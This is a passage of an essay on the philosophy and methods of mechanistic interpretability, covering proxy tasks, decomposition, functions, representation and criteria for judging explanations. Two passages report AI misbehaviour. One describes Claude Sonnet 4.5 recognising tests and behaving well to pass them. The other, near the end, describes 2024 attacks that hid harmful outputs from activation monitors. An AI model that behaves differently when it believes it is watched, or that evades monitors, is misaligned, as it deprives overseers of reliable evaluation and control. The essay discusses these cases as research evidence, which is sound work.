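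These scores depend on the agent as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence that the agent ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a good guess. A more capable investigator might benefit more from the same tools.

### Is it enough that a method works?

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Before the model's release in 2025, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionary features did no better.

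Google DeepMind's team takes this to show that partial understanding can be enough. The team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because dictionaries still leave large errors and because self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. It now judges methods by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on today's models that stand in for problems expected with later ones. It recommends that researchers try simple methods first, such as prompting and probes, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team says it learned little from its first six months of work on dictionaries, because it was measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations and nobody knew how accurate they needed to be.

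A proxy task can still test understanding. If a researcher thinks a certain sentence in a prompt leads a model to deceive, the task might be to stop the deception by changing only that sentence.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding a predictable benefit steers people away from deep science, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The team calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't ask everyone to abandon it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* holds that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each get something right and miss something.

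The team also warns that success on a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss lies the model tells without admitting them. The team recommends continuing to test methods on different kinds of data.

Joshi and colleagues reply that researchers also need a causal account of when a method's success should carry over to new inputs. They accept that methods can work without one, and offer causal inference as a complement to the pragmatic approach. Suppose that in the available data a text's sentiment never changes without its topic changing too. A method might find a direction that appears to represent sentiment but mixes the two. It would pass every test on similar data but could fail on a cheerful text about a normally gloomy topic. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem,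 but a researcher who knew that sentiment and topic had varied together would know what to test next.

This is a good reason to want an explanation as well as a score, particularly for models that don't exist yet and so can't be tested. Acting on it is harder because the guarantees Joshi and colleagues describe depend on assumptions about how the data vary, and researchers may be unable to check those assumptions for a large language model.

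To explain the Sonnet 4.5 result, researchers would have to establish what subtracting the direction changes. If it affects only whether the model detects that it is in a test, the 8% estimates how the model would behave in similar situations outside tests. If it also makes the model less careful, the intervention caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team recognises this difficulty. Subtracting random directions of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect, but not whether this direction has both effects. Researchers would therefore also have to check how the model behaves when nothing in the prompt resembles a test.

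## Is a decomposition into parts an explanation?

To explain why subtracting a direction changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, a researcher would have to say which parts of the model the direction affects and what those parts normally do. Philosophers who study mechanisms think that we explain a system's behaviour by describing its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Applying this view to neural networks assumes that networks have suitable parts and that experiments can reveal what those parts do. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

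### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

Kästner and Crook argue that most research on explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer strategy", choosing one method for each question. A rejected loan applicant might get a list of changes that would have led to approval, while a developer might use LIME to compare two classifiers. Both answers can be useful, but together they don't explain how the network works, because each method detects only one kind of information and nobody connects the results. Kästner and Crook compare the methods to EEG, which records a brain's electrical activity but can't reveal its structure.

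They recommend a coordinated strategy from the life sciences instead. Biologists break a behaviour down into simpler tasks (decomposition), assign each task to a part of the organism (localisation), and sometimes build a model from the proposed parts to see whether it behaves like the original (recomposition). They then revise the account and repeat the process.

Rabiza makes a similar case and distinguishes two kinds of decomposition. Structural decomposition divides a system into physical pieces, and functional decomposition divides its work into tasks. A complete explanation needs both because it must show which pieces carry out which tasks. A network's design already specifies pieces, such as neurons and attention heads, but they often don't match the tasks.

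Using several methods won't help if they all share the same weakness, so Kästner and Crook also want severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the hypothesis would very probably have done worse if it were false. For example, checking whether a network adds three numbers by first computing a + b isn't a severe test if the chosen inputs would give the same test result for a network that first computes b + c.

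The hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve circuit is Kästner and Crook's best example of a severe test, although Rabiza notes that the circuit ends in the fifth of the network's 22 layers. Their other main example, CLIP's susceptibility to written labels, is less convincing. Showing CLIP a few objects with written labels would have revealed it, though they say ordinary testing could not have.

### Do networks divide into parts?

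In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, explained why scientists can often study a complex system one part at a time. Many such systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. For example, in a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room, temperatures even out within a room in minutes but take hours to even out between rooms. Someone studying one room for a few minutes can therefore almost ignore the others, and someone studying the whole building over a day needs only each room's average temperature.

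William Bechtel and Robert Richardson built on this idea in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*. They treated decomposition and localisation as strategies that work well for some systems but fail for others, such as those in which each part's behaviour depends heavily on all the others. Kästner and Crook agree that decomposability is a matter of degree, and consider it an open question how decomposable any particular network is.

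A network whose neurons each have several unrelated jobs may still divide into separate parts if the parts are directions in the space of activations. Suppose two neurons hold h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and later layers recover a and b from half their sum and half their difference. With a = 3 and b = 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. If we set the first neuron to zero, later layers recover a = 1 and b = −1, which are both wrong. If we instead remove the direction (1, 1)/√2, the neurons hold 1 and −1, and later layers recover a = 0 and the correct b = 1. The separate parts for a and b in this network are the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

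Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested real networks for parts of this kind. They looked for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one task but spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. Neuroscientists treat this as the best evidence for separate functions. The researchers trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks, then focused on two with no steps in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

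In each network, they looked for one set of neurons or directions per task and left everything else in a remainder. Their score rises when removing a set damages only its own task, and a score of 0 means no double dissociation. Each network's activation function was either softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) or tanh (which squeezes values to between −1 and 1).

| Parts | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
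|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at other angles | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the score in the tanh networks only to 0.08. Someone who studied single neurons would therefore have wrongly concluded that those networks had no separate parts for the two tasks. However, unrelated tasks are the easiest to separate, and the remainder also contained information relevant to the tasks.

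Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in vision models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. They write in their abstract that these separate "under subspace ablation", but in their experiments they only checked which images or sentences were close together in each subspace. They did not remove the content subspace and test whether the model could still recognise objects. The evidence from these larger models, like evidence from a probe, therefore shows that the information is separable but not that the model uses it separately.

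Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much a transformer's layers depend on one another. If layer j adds an update gⱼ(h) to the residual stream h, an earlier layer i can change that update by

U = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

For example, if h starts at 1, layer i adds h, and layer j adds h², then layer j adds 4 when layer i is present and 1 when it isn't, so U is 3. Kim and Lim divide this by the size of layer j's actual update, giving 0.75. For larger groups, they run every subset of the layers and subtract the effects of smaller subsets, leaving the computation that the layers produce only together.

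One study measured the computation that groups of two to six neighbouring layers perform jointly, comparing early and late versions of seven language models. Its relative size grew in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.11 to 0.54. Deleting the joint computation there multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 809, while deleting a random direction of the same size doubled it. The difference was much smaller in Amber-7B (1.8 times against 1.05).

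A network can have distinct parts even though its layers clearly don't work independently. Suppose one layer detects a repeated name and the next uses that signal to choose the other name. The second layer's update depends heavily on the first, so U would be large even though the two layers have distinct functions. To judge whether a network is nearly decomposable, researchers would also need to know whether its layers exchange a few simple signals or affect one another in many ways, which Kim and Lim's measure doesn't distinguish. The measure also covers only neighbouring layers, and skipping some layers can put the model in states it never normally enters.

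Kästner and Crook answer doubts about decomposability by arguing that a part can be spread over many neurons, and that better methods keep increasing the range of systems researchers can usefully divide. This is reasonable, but if every failure leads to a search for more unusual parts, no result could show that a network doesn't divide. Researchers can make such a result possible by limiting in advance what counts as a part, as Saha and colleagues did.

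### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

Only some of what is inside a system helps to produce a given behaviour. When someone does mental arithmetic, blood flow changes in parts of the brain, but Craver doesn't count those changes as part of the mechanism for arithmetic. His 2007 test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, mutual manipulability, requires that changing the part changes the whole and that changing the whole changes the part.

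Critics object that a proper intervention on the whole must not directly change its parts, but anything that changes the whole directly changes some of them. For example, a conductor can't make a choir louder without making at least some of the singers louder. The choir's volume consists of the singers' volume, so the singers' volume isn't an effect of it.

In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replaced the whole with a process that runs from an input to an output. A component belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. Their example is a worm that moves backwards when something touches its head, and the mechanism includes the nerve cells that carry the signal from the head to the muscles. They consider four conditions enough to establish that a part belongs:

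- Blocking the part while the input is present changes or prevents the output.
- Activating the part artificially produces the output.
- Giving the normal input activates the part and produces the output.
- The artificial changes involve the same kind of activity as the normal run, within an overlapping range.

The last condition would help with networks, where setting an activation to zero or adding noise can produce a state that never normally occurs. But whether a part meets it depends on how the researcher describes the part. In Makelov and colleagues' copying network, swapping along one direction gives it a value it normally has for another input, so the direction meets all four conditions. The same swap activates a unit that is otherwise always inactive, so that unit fails the last condition. The four conditions therefore aren't enough without a way to choose how to describe the parts.

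*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) adds that the conditions can show that a part belongs to a mechanism but never that it doesn't. If a person with two kidneys loses either one, the other compensates and keeps the concentration of the blood under control. Both kidneys belong to the mechanism, as Craver and colleagues accept, so a part can fail the first condition and still belong. GPT-2's backup name movers raise the same problem.

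They also object that the new account turns the relation between a whole and its parts into ordinary causation. Touching the worm's head changes the input, but changing how the worm responds to touch would require something like rewiring its brain. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* likewise concludes that the new account reduces to causal mediation. This matters to philosophers who want a special kind of explanation for wholes and parts, but it matters less for networks, since researchers can measure mediation directly with path patching and test for redundancy by removing parts together.

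Craver and colleagues also insist that a mechanism is always a mechanism for doing something, so there is no "mechanism of the worm". By the same reasoning, GPT-2 has no single mechanism, only mechanisms for particular tasks, such as choosing a name or completing a date. Kästner and Crook want to explain how a network works as a whole, which would mean explaining many mechanisms and how they share parts if Craver and colleagues are right.

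### When is an effect also a function?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping seems to be its function. A part of a network can likewise have several effects, and an experiment that reveals one of them doesn't establish what the part is for.

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is its contribution to whichever ability of the larger system someone wants to explain. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain how the body circulates blood, but to thump if we want to explain how the body makes diagnosis by stethoscope possible. Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, think functions depend on history. In their view, the heart's function is to pump because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped, and the thump has no function even if doctors find it useful.

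Ablation and patching can provide evidence that a part has a function in Cummins's sense for the behaviour under study. Showing that it has a function in the historical sense requires evidence about training. Gradient descent resembles natural selection because it changes weights according to their effect on the error. But it adjusts one network instead of choosing among many, so some parts may survive only because nothing in training worked against them.

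GPT-2's negative name movers show how the two senses can differ. When the model chooses between Mary and John, these heads' contribution to the task is to lower the score of the correct name. Training probably didn't favour them for that effect. They may be useful on other text, perhaps by stopping the model from repeating words too readily. Researchers could test this by measuring the heads' effect on a broad sample of the training text and tracking how they developed. The curve detectors' unexplained response to comb-like shapes is another unclear case.

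Rabiza defends the idea that a network is a mechanism. Under a strict definition, a mechanism has physical parts, while a network is usually a mathematical description that a computer simulates. Rabiza replies that such a description can be a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out the hardware on purpose, and that computing systems are mechanisms because of what they are for. This appeal to purpose works better for whole networks than for their parts, because a developer may want a network to classify photographs, but nobody planned for a particular neuron to detect curves.

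The relevant sense of function depends on the question. Researchers who want to predict what a model will do need to know all of a part's effects, including side effects. But they need something like the historical sense to say that a part is malfunctioning, because a part can malfunction only if there is something it is supposed to do.

### One correct decomposition, or several?

Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as "carving neural networks at their joints", a metaphor from Plato. Williams and colleagues object that this assumes a network has one natural set of parts, whatever the researcher wants to know. Biologists instead work at several levels, studying organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is more real than the others. What counts as a single step at one level often has its own mechanism at another. For example, a nerve cell's firing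 might be one step in an explanation of movement, but it also depends on tiny channels opening and closing in the cell.

Williams and colleagues therefore recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of the same system for different purposes. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene. On this view, feature splitting in sparse autoencoders may not be a failure, because dictionaries of different sizes could suit different purposes.

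This works well for some of the features for base64 text, but it doesn't justify every disagreement between dictionaries. A feature labelled "starts with S" that doesn't activate on the word "short" is mislabelled, whatever the researcher's purpose. Two decompositions are compatible if they describe different levels of detail, but they conflict if they predict different results for the same experiment.

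The network also limits which decompositions are useful. In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, removing certain directions disrupted one task and largely spared the other, but removing groups of neurons did not separate the tasks in this way. The separation doesn't depend on a researcher's goals, though those goals may determine whether it is interesting.

### Are networks too complex to summarise?

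Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Scientists usually study such systems through their large-scale patterns. A weather forecaster doesn't track every molecule in the air, and a psychologist doesn't explain a decision by listing what every neuron contributed.

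They also note that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while people can hold only about a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If it captured everything the model did, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model.

That argument works against a complete explanation but not against explanations of particular behaviours. An account of how a model predicts one name rather than another doesn't have to include all the information about chemistry stored in the model. Kästner and Crook add that many parameters can follow one pattern, as in the curve circuit. Much of a language model's size may also go towards storing facts, and one description of how the model retrieves them could cover many of them.

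Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, and a model may be most dangerous in those cases. They mention a 2023 study of a 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla in which researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task, but those parts worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers often don't need every detail. But researchers looking for rare and serious failures can't leave out rare cases.

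Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with large-scale patterns. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. They note in support that models often behave much as before after losing whole layers. Kim and Lim found that this depends greatly on which layers are missing. Removing layers 22 to 25 from Pythia-6.9B roughly doubled its perplexity, from 19 to 40, while removing layers 3 to 6 raised it to more than 8,000.

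The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms exist at many levels, so looking for them doesn't require starting with the smallest parts. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as part of the search for mechanisms. Even a weather system has large parts, such as fronts and areas of low pressure, and a forecaster can explain a storm by how these parts interact.

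A network might still not divide usefully at any level. Rabiza mentions an alternative for such cases, topological explanations, which attribute a system's behaviour to the overall pattern of its connections. For example, a disease can spread quickly through a population if a few long-distance links connect otherwise separate groups, regardless of who is in those groups. Such an explanation doesn't describe what any particular part does, so it could be useful without identifying a mechanism in the usual sense.

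### Many ways to produce the same behaviour

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be one particular state of the human brain, because an octopus might feel pain with a very different nervous system. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. If many internal states can produce the same behaviour in a network, an explanation that describes one of them may miss the rest.

Differences between networks aren't a serious problem for this kind of explanation. One network can do modular addition by the Clock method and another by the Pizza method, and researchers can still describe each one's mechanism. Kästner and Crook also cite a principle from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins that implies that systems able to do complex tasks efficiently should work in similar ways. Modular addition may therefore be a poor guide to larger models, because it is simple enough to allow many solutions.

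Differences within a single network are a bigger problem. Because of self-repair, the parts that produce an answer after an ablation may not be the ones that produced it before. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues also showed that attackers can hide a behaviour from methods that monitor activations, including probes and sparse autoencoders. They found inputs that made a model give harmful answers while its activations looked harmless. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors detected almost none of them. The researchers repeatedly retrained a monitor on earlier attacks, but new attacks still got past it for more than 70 rounds.

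The attacks show that an explanation tested only on ordinary inputs may fail on inputs designed to evade it. They don't show that harmful behaviour has no fixed basis in the model, which would mean that no list of parts could explain it. The monitors may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies harmful answers, in which case an attacker could remove what the monitors detect and leave the cause in place. Different attacks may also share steps near the output, because every successful attack has to make the model's final layers produce harmful text.

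### Building an explanation in stages

Hu and colleagues propose a "logic of inference" for getting from individual experiments to an explanation. They start from the principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. They then offer five more principles, which amount to these questions:

- Is this the right kind of part? Researchers should treat their choice of neurons, directions or circuits as a hypothesis and check other levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists could still read information about a task from groups of neurons after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to it.
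- Does the network use the information that the part carries?
- What does the part do with it? A proposed role should predict which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave alone.
- How do the parts depend on one another?
- What stays the same in other conditions or in other networks?

An experiment on mice shows how researchers can test how parts depend on each other. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of one brain area show activity that predicts the movement. In 2016, Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side and found that its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan for the movement and help restore it in the other. Researchers could test GPT-2 the same way by removing the main and backup name movers separately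 and then together.

The answer to one question can also change the answer to another. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may learn different features that still occupy the same subspace. If so, the subspace may be a better choice of part than any of the features, and the researchers should go back to the first question. Hu and colleagues therefore describe their principles as a process to repeat.

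This is a sensible way to combine evidence, and it doesn't depend on finding one perfect decomposition. But the principles don't specify how much evidence is enough or how to choose between explanations that pass every test. Looking for what stays the same can also hide useful differences, such as those between the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

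## Does saying what a part represents explain anything?

Researchers who divide a network into parts usually label the parts. One neuron in InceptionV1 is called a "curve detector", and one feature in a language model is called "Golden Gate Bridge". The network would produce the same outputs without these labels, so it isn't obvious what they add to an account of which parts affect which.

### The part and what it stands for

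Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a street map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the layout of the streets. In a network, the vehicle might be a neuron's activation or a direction in activation space, and the content might be a curve. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams points out that AI researchers use "feature" for both. For example, Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that features are "connected by weights", which describes vehicles, but they also used the word for content when they mentioned "dog related features, including heads".

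We can ask what content a classifier represents, such as dogs or only fluffy things, and what vehicle it uses to represent that content, such as single neurons or directions. Answering one question can leave the other open. For example, when Cammarata reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, he changed the content attributed to it but still treated the neuron as the vehicle.

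### What gives a part its content?

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, observes that philosophers have not agreed on an answer to this question, although psychology and neuroscience constantly rely on the idea of content.

The simplest answer is correlation. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a very weak concept of representation, on which any state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not anything uses the information. A person's heart rate would then represent how excited they are. The usual measure is mutual information:

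I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows Y. If half the photographs in a set show a certain bridge, the uncertainty about whether a photograph shows it is 1 bit. A feature that is active on exactly those photographs removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit, while a feature that is active at random removes none.

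Correlation is too common to be enough for representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that mutual information is symmetric, so the bridge carries as much information about the feature as the feature does about the bridge. In his example, a map of Toronto also carries information about which ink the printer had available, but it isn't a map of the ink. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise distinguishes carrying information, as tree rings do about a tree's age, from playing the role of a representation in a system.

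If a feature's content is whatever it correlates with, there is also no room for error. Suppose the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active on photographs of Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge too, which is another red suspension bridge. It seems natural to say that the network has mistaken one bridge for the other, but on this view the feature's content is "the Golden Gate Bridge or the 25 de Abril Bridge", and it was right both times. Every apparent mistake adds another item to the feature's content. This is the disjunction problem, which *Teleological Functionalism* presents as a reason to bring functions into the theory. Choosing the strongest correlation wouldn't help, because "red suspension bridge" fits these activations better than the intended label does.

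A second answer is that what a state represents depends on how later parts of the network use it. This rules out information that goes unused, such as the second copy of x in the small network. But use alone doesn't explain error either. If later layers always turn the feature into the words "San Francisco", that can be a mistake only if there is something those layers are supposed to do.

Ruth Millikan and others derive this standard from a part's history of selection (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). A state in a frog's visual system makes the frog snap at small dark moving things. Snapping helped its ancestors survive because those things were usually food, so Millikan takes the state to represent food. The state is therefore wrong when the frog snaps at a lead pellet.

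Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that teleological theories of content explain error better than their rivals but controversially make content depend on the past. If someone reproduced a trained network's weights by chance, the copy would behave identically, but according to these theories its features would represent nothing.

Shea combines all three ideas. His theory starts with an outcome that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances because of natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival, or deliberate design. A part represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

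Training gives networks the kind of history this theory needs, but it doesn't settle what their features represent. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives. The first stage trains them to predict text, so the feature might represent passages about the Golden Gate Bridge rather than the bridge itself. Later training that rewards correct answers would strengthen the case that it represents the bridge.

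### Is the label only shorthand?

Shea thinks that saying what a part represents helps explain behavior. In one of his examples, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. The squirrel represents where the feeder is whichever route it takes, and a separate account of the nerve signals behind each route would leave out this common factor.

Egan (2020) replies in *Content is pragmatic* that scientists can describe the common pattern without mentioning representation. They can say that an internal state correlates with the feeder's location and guides the squirrel's movements. Calling the state a representation of the location is a convenient gloss on those facts. She also argues that Shea's theory settles on one content only because theorists prefer simple explanations. The frog's state correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Shea prefers "nutritious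 flying object" because it explains how the frog gets fed without needing the extra fact that small dark things are usually food.

Egan quotes Shea's response that those who raise this objection accept everything he needs and dispute only the word "representation". Egan denies that the disagreement is merely verbal. Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, also defends the reality of content, arguing that agents must be able to misrepresent things to learn from their mistakes.

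The dispute matters less for someone studying a network than it might seem, because Shea and Egan agree about the facts behind a good label: what the part correlates with and what the rest of the system does as a result. A label is useful when it summarizes those facts well enough to predict new ones. The label "curve" predicts that the neurons will respond strongly to computer-generated curves, and Cammarata's team found that they do. The same result could be calculated from the weights, but nobody would do that by hand.

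Yetman thinks content can also explain how a language model handles unfamiliar questions. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. When they changed which code went with which name but kept the relations between the colours the same, the figure was 36%, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random.

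A representation of how colours relate to one another could explain success with the changed pairings, but a stored list of codes and names couldn't. This evidence comes only from behaviour, so the representation remains a how-possibly explanation until someone finds it in the network and alters it. Yetman accepts that such tests are suggestive but not conclusive.

### Putting one label to the test

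Harding turns the philosophical theories into three conditions for saying that activations represent a property:

- Information: a probe can predict the property from the activations.
- Use: removing the information makes the network's output worse.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can indicate the wrong thing, and correcting it makes the output better.

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to intervene in a way that makes probes less certain about that property. If a probe gives 90% to "Golden Gate Bridge" and 10% to "something else", its uncertainty is 0.47 bits. An intervention that changes these to 50% each raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. The same intervention must leave probes for every other property almost unchanged. Otherwise, removing information about whether a noun is singular or plural might also disrupt information about the sentence's grammar, and the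 researcher would wrongly attribute the effects of that disruption to the loss of the noun's number.

The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature comes from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. The feature was active on text about the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, which is good evidence for the first condition. Anthropic's researchers, quoted on Willison's blog, later described a similarly broad feature for eyes. It was active on eyes in faces made of typed characters, in code for drawing pictures and in prose. This breadth rules out some narrower labels, but it is still only evidence that a feature carries information.

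Templeton and colleagues also fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but not that the model relies on the feature when someone asks which city the bridge is in. To test that, a researcher would remove the feature's information and check whether the answer got worse while the model's information about, say, San Francisco's other landmarks stayed the same.

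The Lisbon photograph would test the third condition. Suppose the feature is active and the model answers "San Francisco". We could then correct the activations so that they no longer indicate the Golden Gate Bridge. If the answer changes to "Lisbon", the feature was misrepresenting the photograph. If the answer stays the same, something else may have caused the mistake.

Nobody can carry out Harding's tests perfectly, because they involve every plausible probe and every other property. She treats the choice of probes as an open problem. Williams and colleagues report her argument that the standard method of repeatedly deleting directions can't separate the intended content from confounding content. Amnesic probing uses this method. Its results for BERT therefore show that something in the deleted directions mattered, but they are weaker evidence that the labelled property did.

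Yetman accepts versions of the first two conditions but rejects the third. He imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who uses only highways will do as well with this map as with an accurate one, so misrepresentation doesn't always cause failure. This is a fair objection to Harding's practical test, since correcting the side streets wouldn't improve the driver's journey. But the map still misrepresents the side streets, so the example doesn't show that something can be a representation if it can't misrepresent.

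He also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. Such generality is a reasonable ideal, but tying a label to a task discourages researchers from claiming too much. The label "mentions of living rooms" would have been justified on an English task but not on a French one, because the feature ignored the French phrase.

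### Can a simplified account explain?

Even a well-tested label simplifies. *The Story So Far* gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, in which case a strict critic would call the label false.

Many successful scientific explanations are false in the same way. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. The philosopher Angela Potochnik argued in a 2017 book that such idealisations help people understand because they bring out one causal pattern and ignore others. Which pattern matters depends on what people want to know. In 2022 Will Fleisher applied this idea to post-hoc explanation, arguing that a simple model fitted to a network's behaviour can provide real understanding of the network even though the model works differently inside.

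This defence works only if the simplification preserves the pattern the user cares about. Physicists know why the gas law fails and roughly when, such as at very high pressure, but people who use a feature label seldom know when or why it fails. The imitation of COMPAS shows how a simplified account can predict well and still mislead.

A simplified account may also give only a feeling of understanding. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct, because it often comes from overconfidence. That year, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people gave lower ratings of their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, after trying to explain how they work. Someone who looked at only one dataset could be similarly overconfident about the BERT neurons whose apparent theme changed with the dataset.

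Potochnik and Fleisher can accept this criticism, since they don't claim that every satisfying story conveys understanding. The test is whether the person can use the story to answer new questions, including what would happen if a part changed.

### Does the network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an implicit explanation, because it can handle new inputs only if its internal structure captures some of the regularities in its training data. Researchers therefore need to extract that structure rather than invent an explanation.

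They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts also match the network's activations at each layer. For example, two networks can compute the minimum of two numbers with hidden units that behave differently, so an account of one would be behaviourally faithful to the other without being explanatorily faithful.

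The distinction is useful, but "implicit explanation" seems to be another name for the mechanism. A stomach contains the mechanism of digestion but no explanation of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has only one such explanation, which is harder to accept because several algorithms may fit the same activations under different maps.

They define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements. Its explanations must be:

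- model-level, meaning that they concern the network itself and not the software around it, such as search tools;
- ontic, meaning that they refer to things that really exist in the network;
- causal-mechanistic, meaning that they trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output;
- falsifiable, meaning that they make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Taken strictly, the third requirement excludes even the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between Mary and John, since nobody has explained why some of its heads attend where they do. The second requirement may conflict with Potochnik and Fleisher less than it appears to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with ones that use idealisations to make things easier to grasp, but an explanation can leave things out without inventing anything. For example, a description of the curve circuit that ignores colour still refers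 to real neurons and weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that people always interpret a network at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on the purpose.

### Choosing the better explanation

When two explanations meet the four requirements, researchers need some way to choose between them. In 2023 and 2024, two teams published incompatible accounts of how small networks combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task that generalises modular addition. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case to argue for a shared list of virtues for judging explanations. They think an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be true.

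Some are familiar. Accuracy is how probable the explanation makes the existing data, and fruitfulness is how probable it makes new data. Simplicity could mean having few parts, a short description or a short program, and the three can rank explanations differently. Co-explanation is less familiar, and measures how well an account links separate observations:

log₂ [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

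Suppose that, under explanation E, two tasks depend on the same attention head, so removing it will harm both or neither. If each task has a ½ chance of being harmed, the chance that both are harmed is also ½. If the harms were independent, that chance would be only ¼. E's score is log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. In their version, no small edit should improve this score, where k(E) measures complexity:

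log P(data | E) − k(E)

Adding "except the word *short*" to the label "starts with S" improves the label if the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. But this formula only identifies an explanation that is better than similar ones. A completely different explanation could score just as well or better, so requiring an explanation to be hard to vary doesn't solve the identifiability problem.

They judge sparse autoencoders falsifiable but partly ad hoc, since a researcher can always enlarge the dictionary or let more features be active. They think circuit explanations do better at identifying causes but rarely connect one task to another. They prefer compact proofs, which Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024 using small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. In this approach, researchers use their explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.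 Running every possible input would also prove a bound, without any understanding of the network, but a good explanation should allow a much shorter proof of a bound nearly as high.

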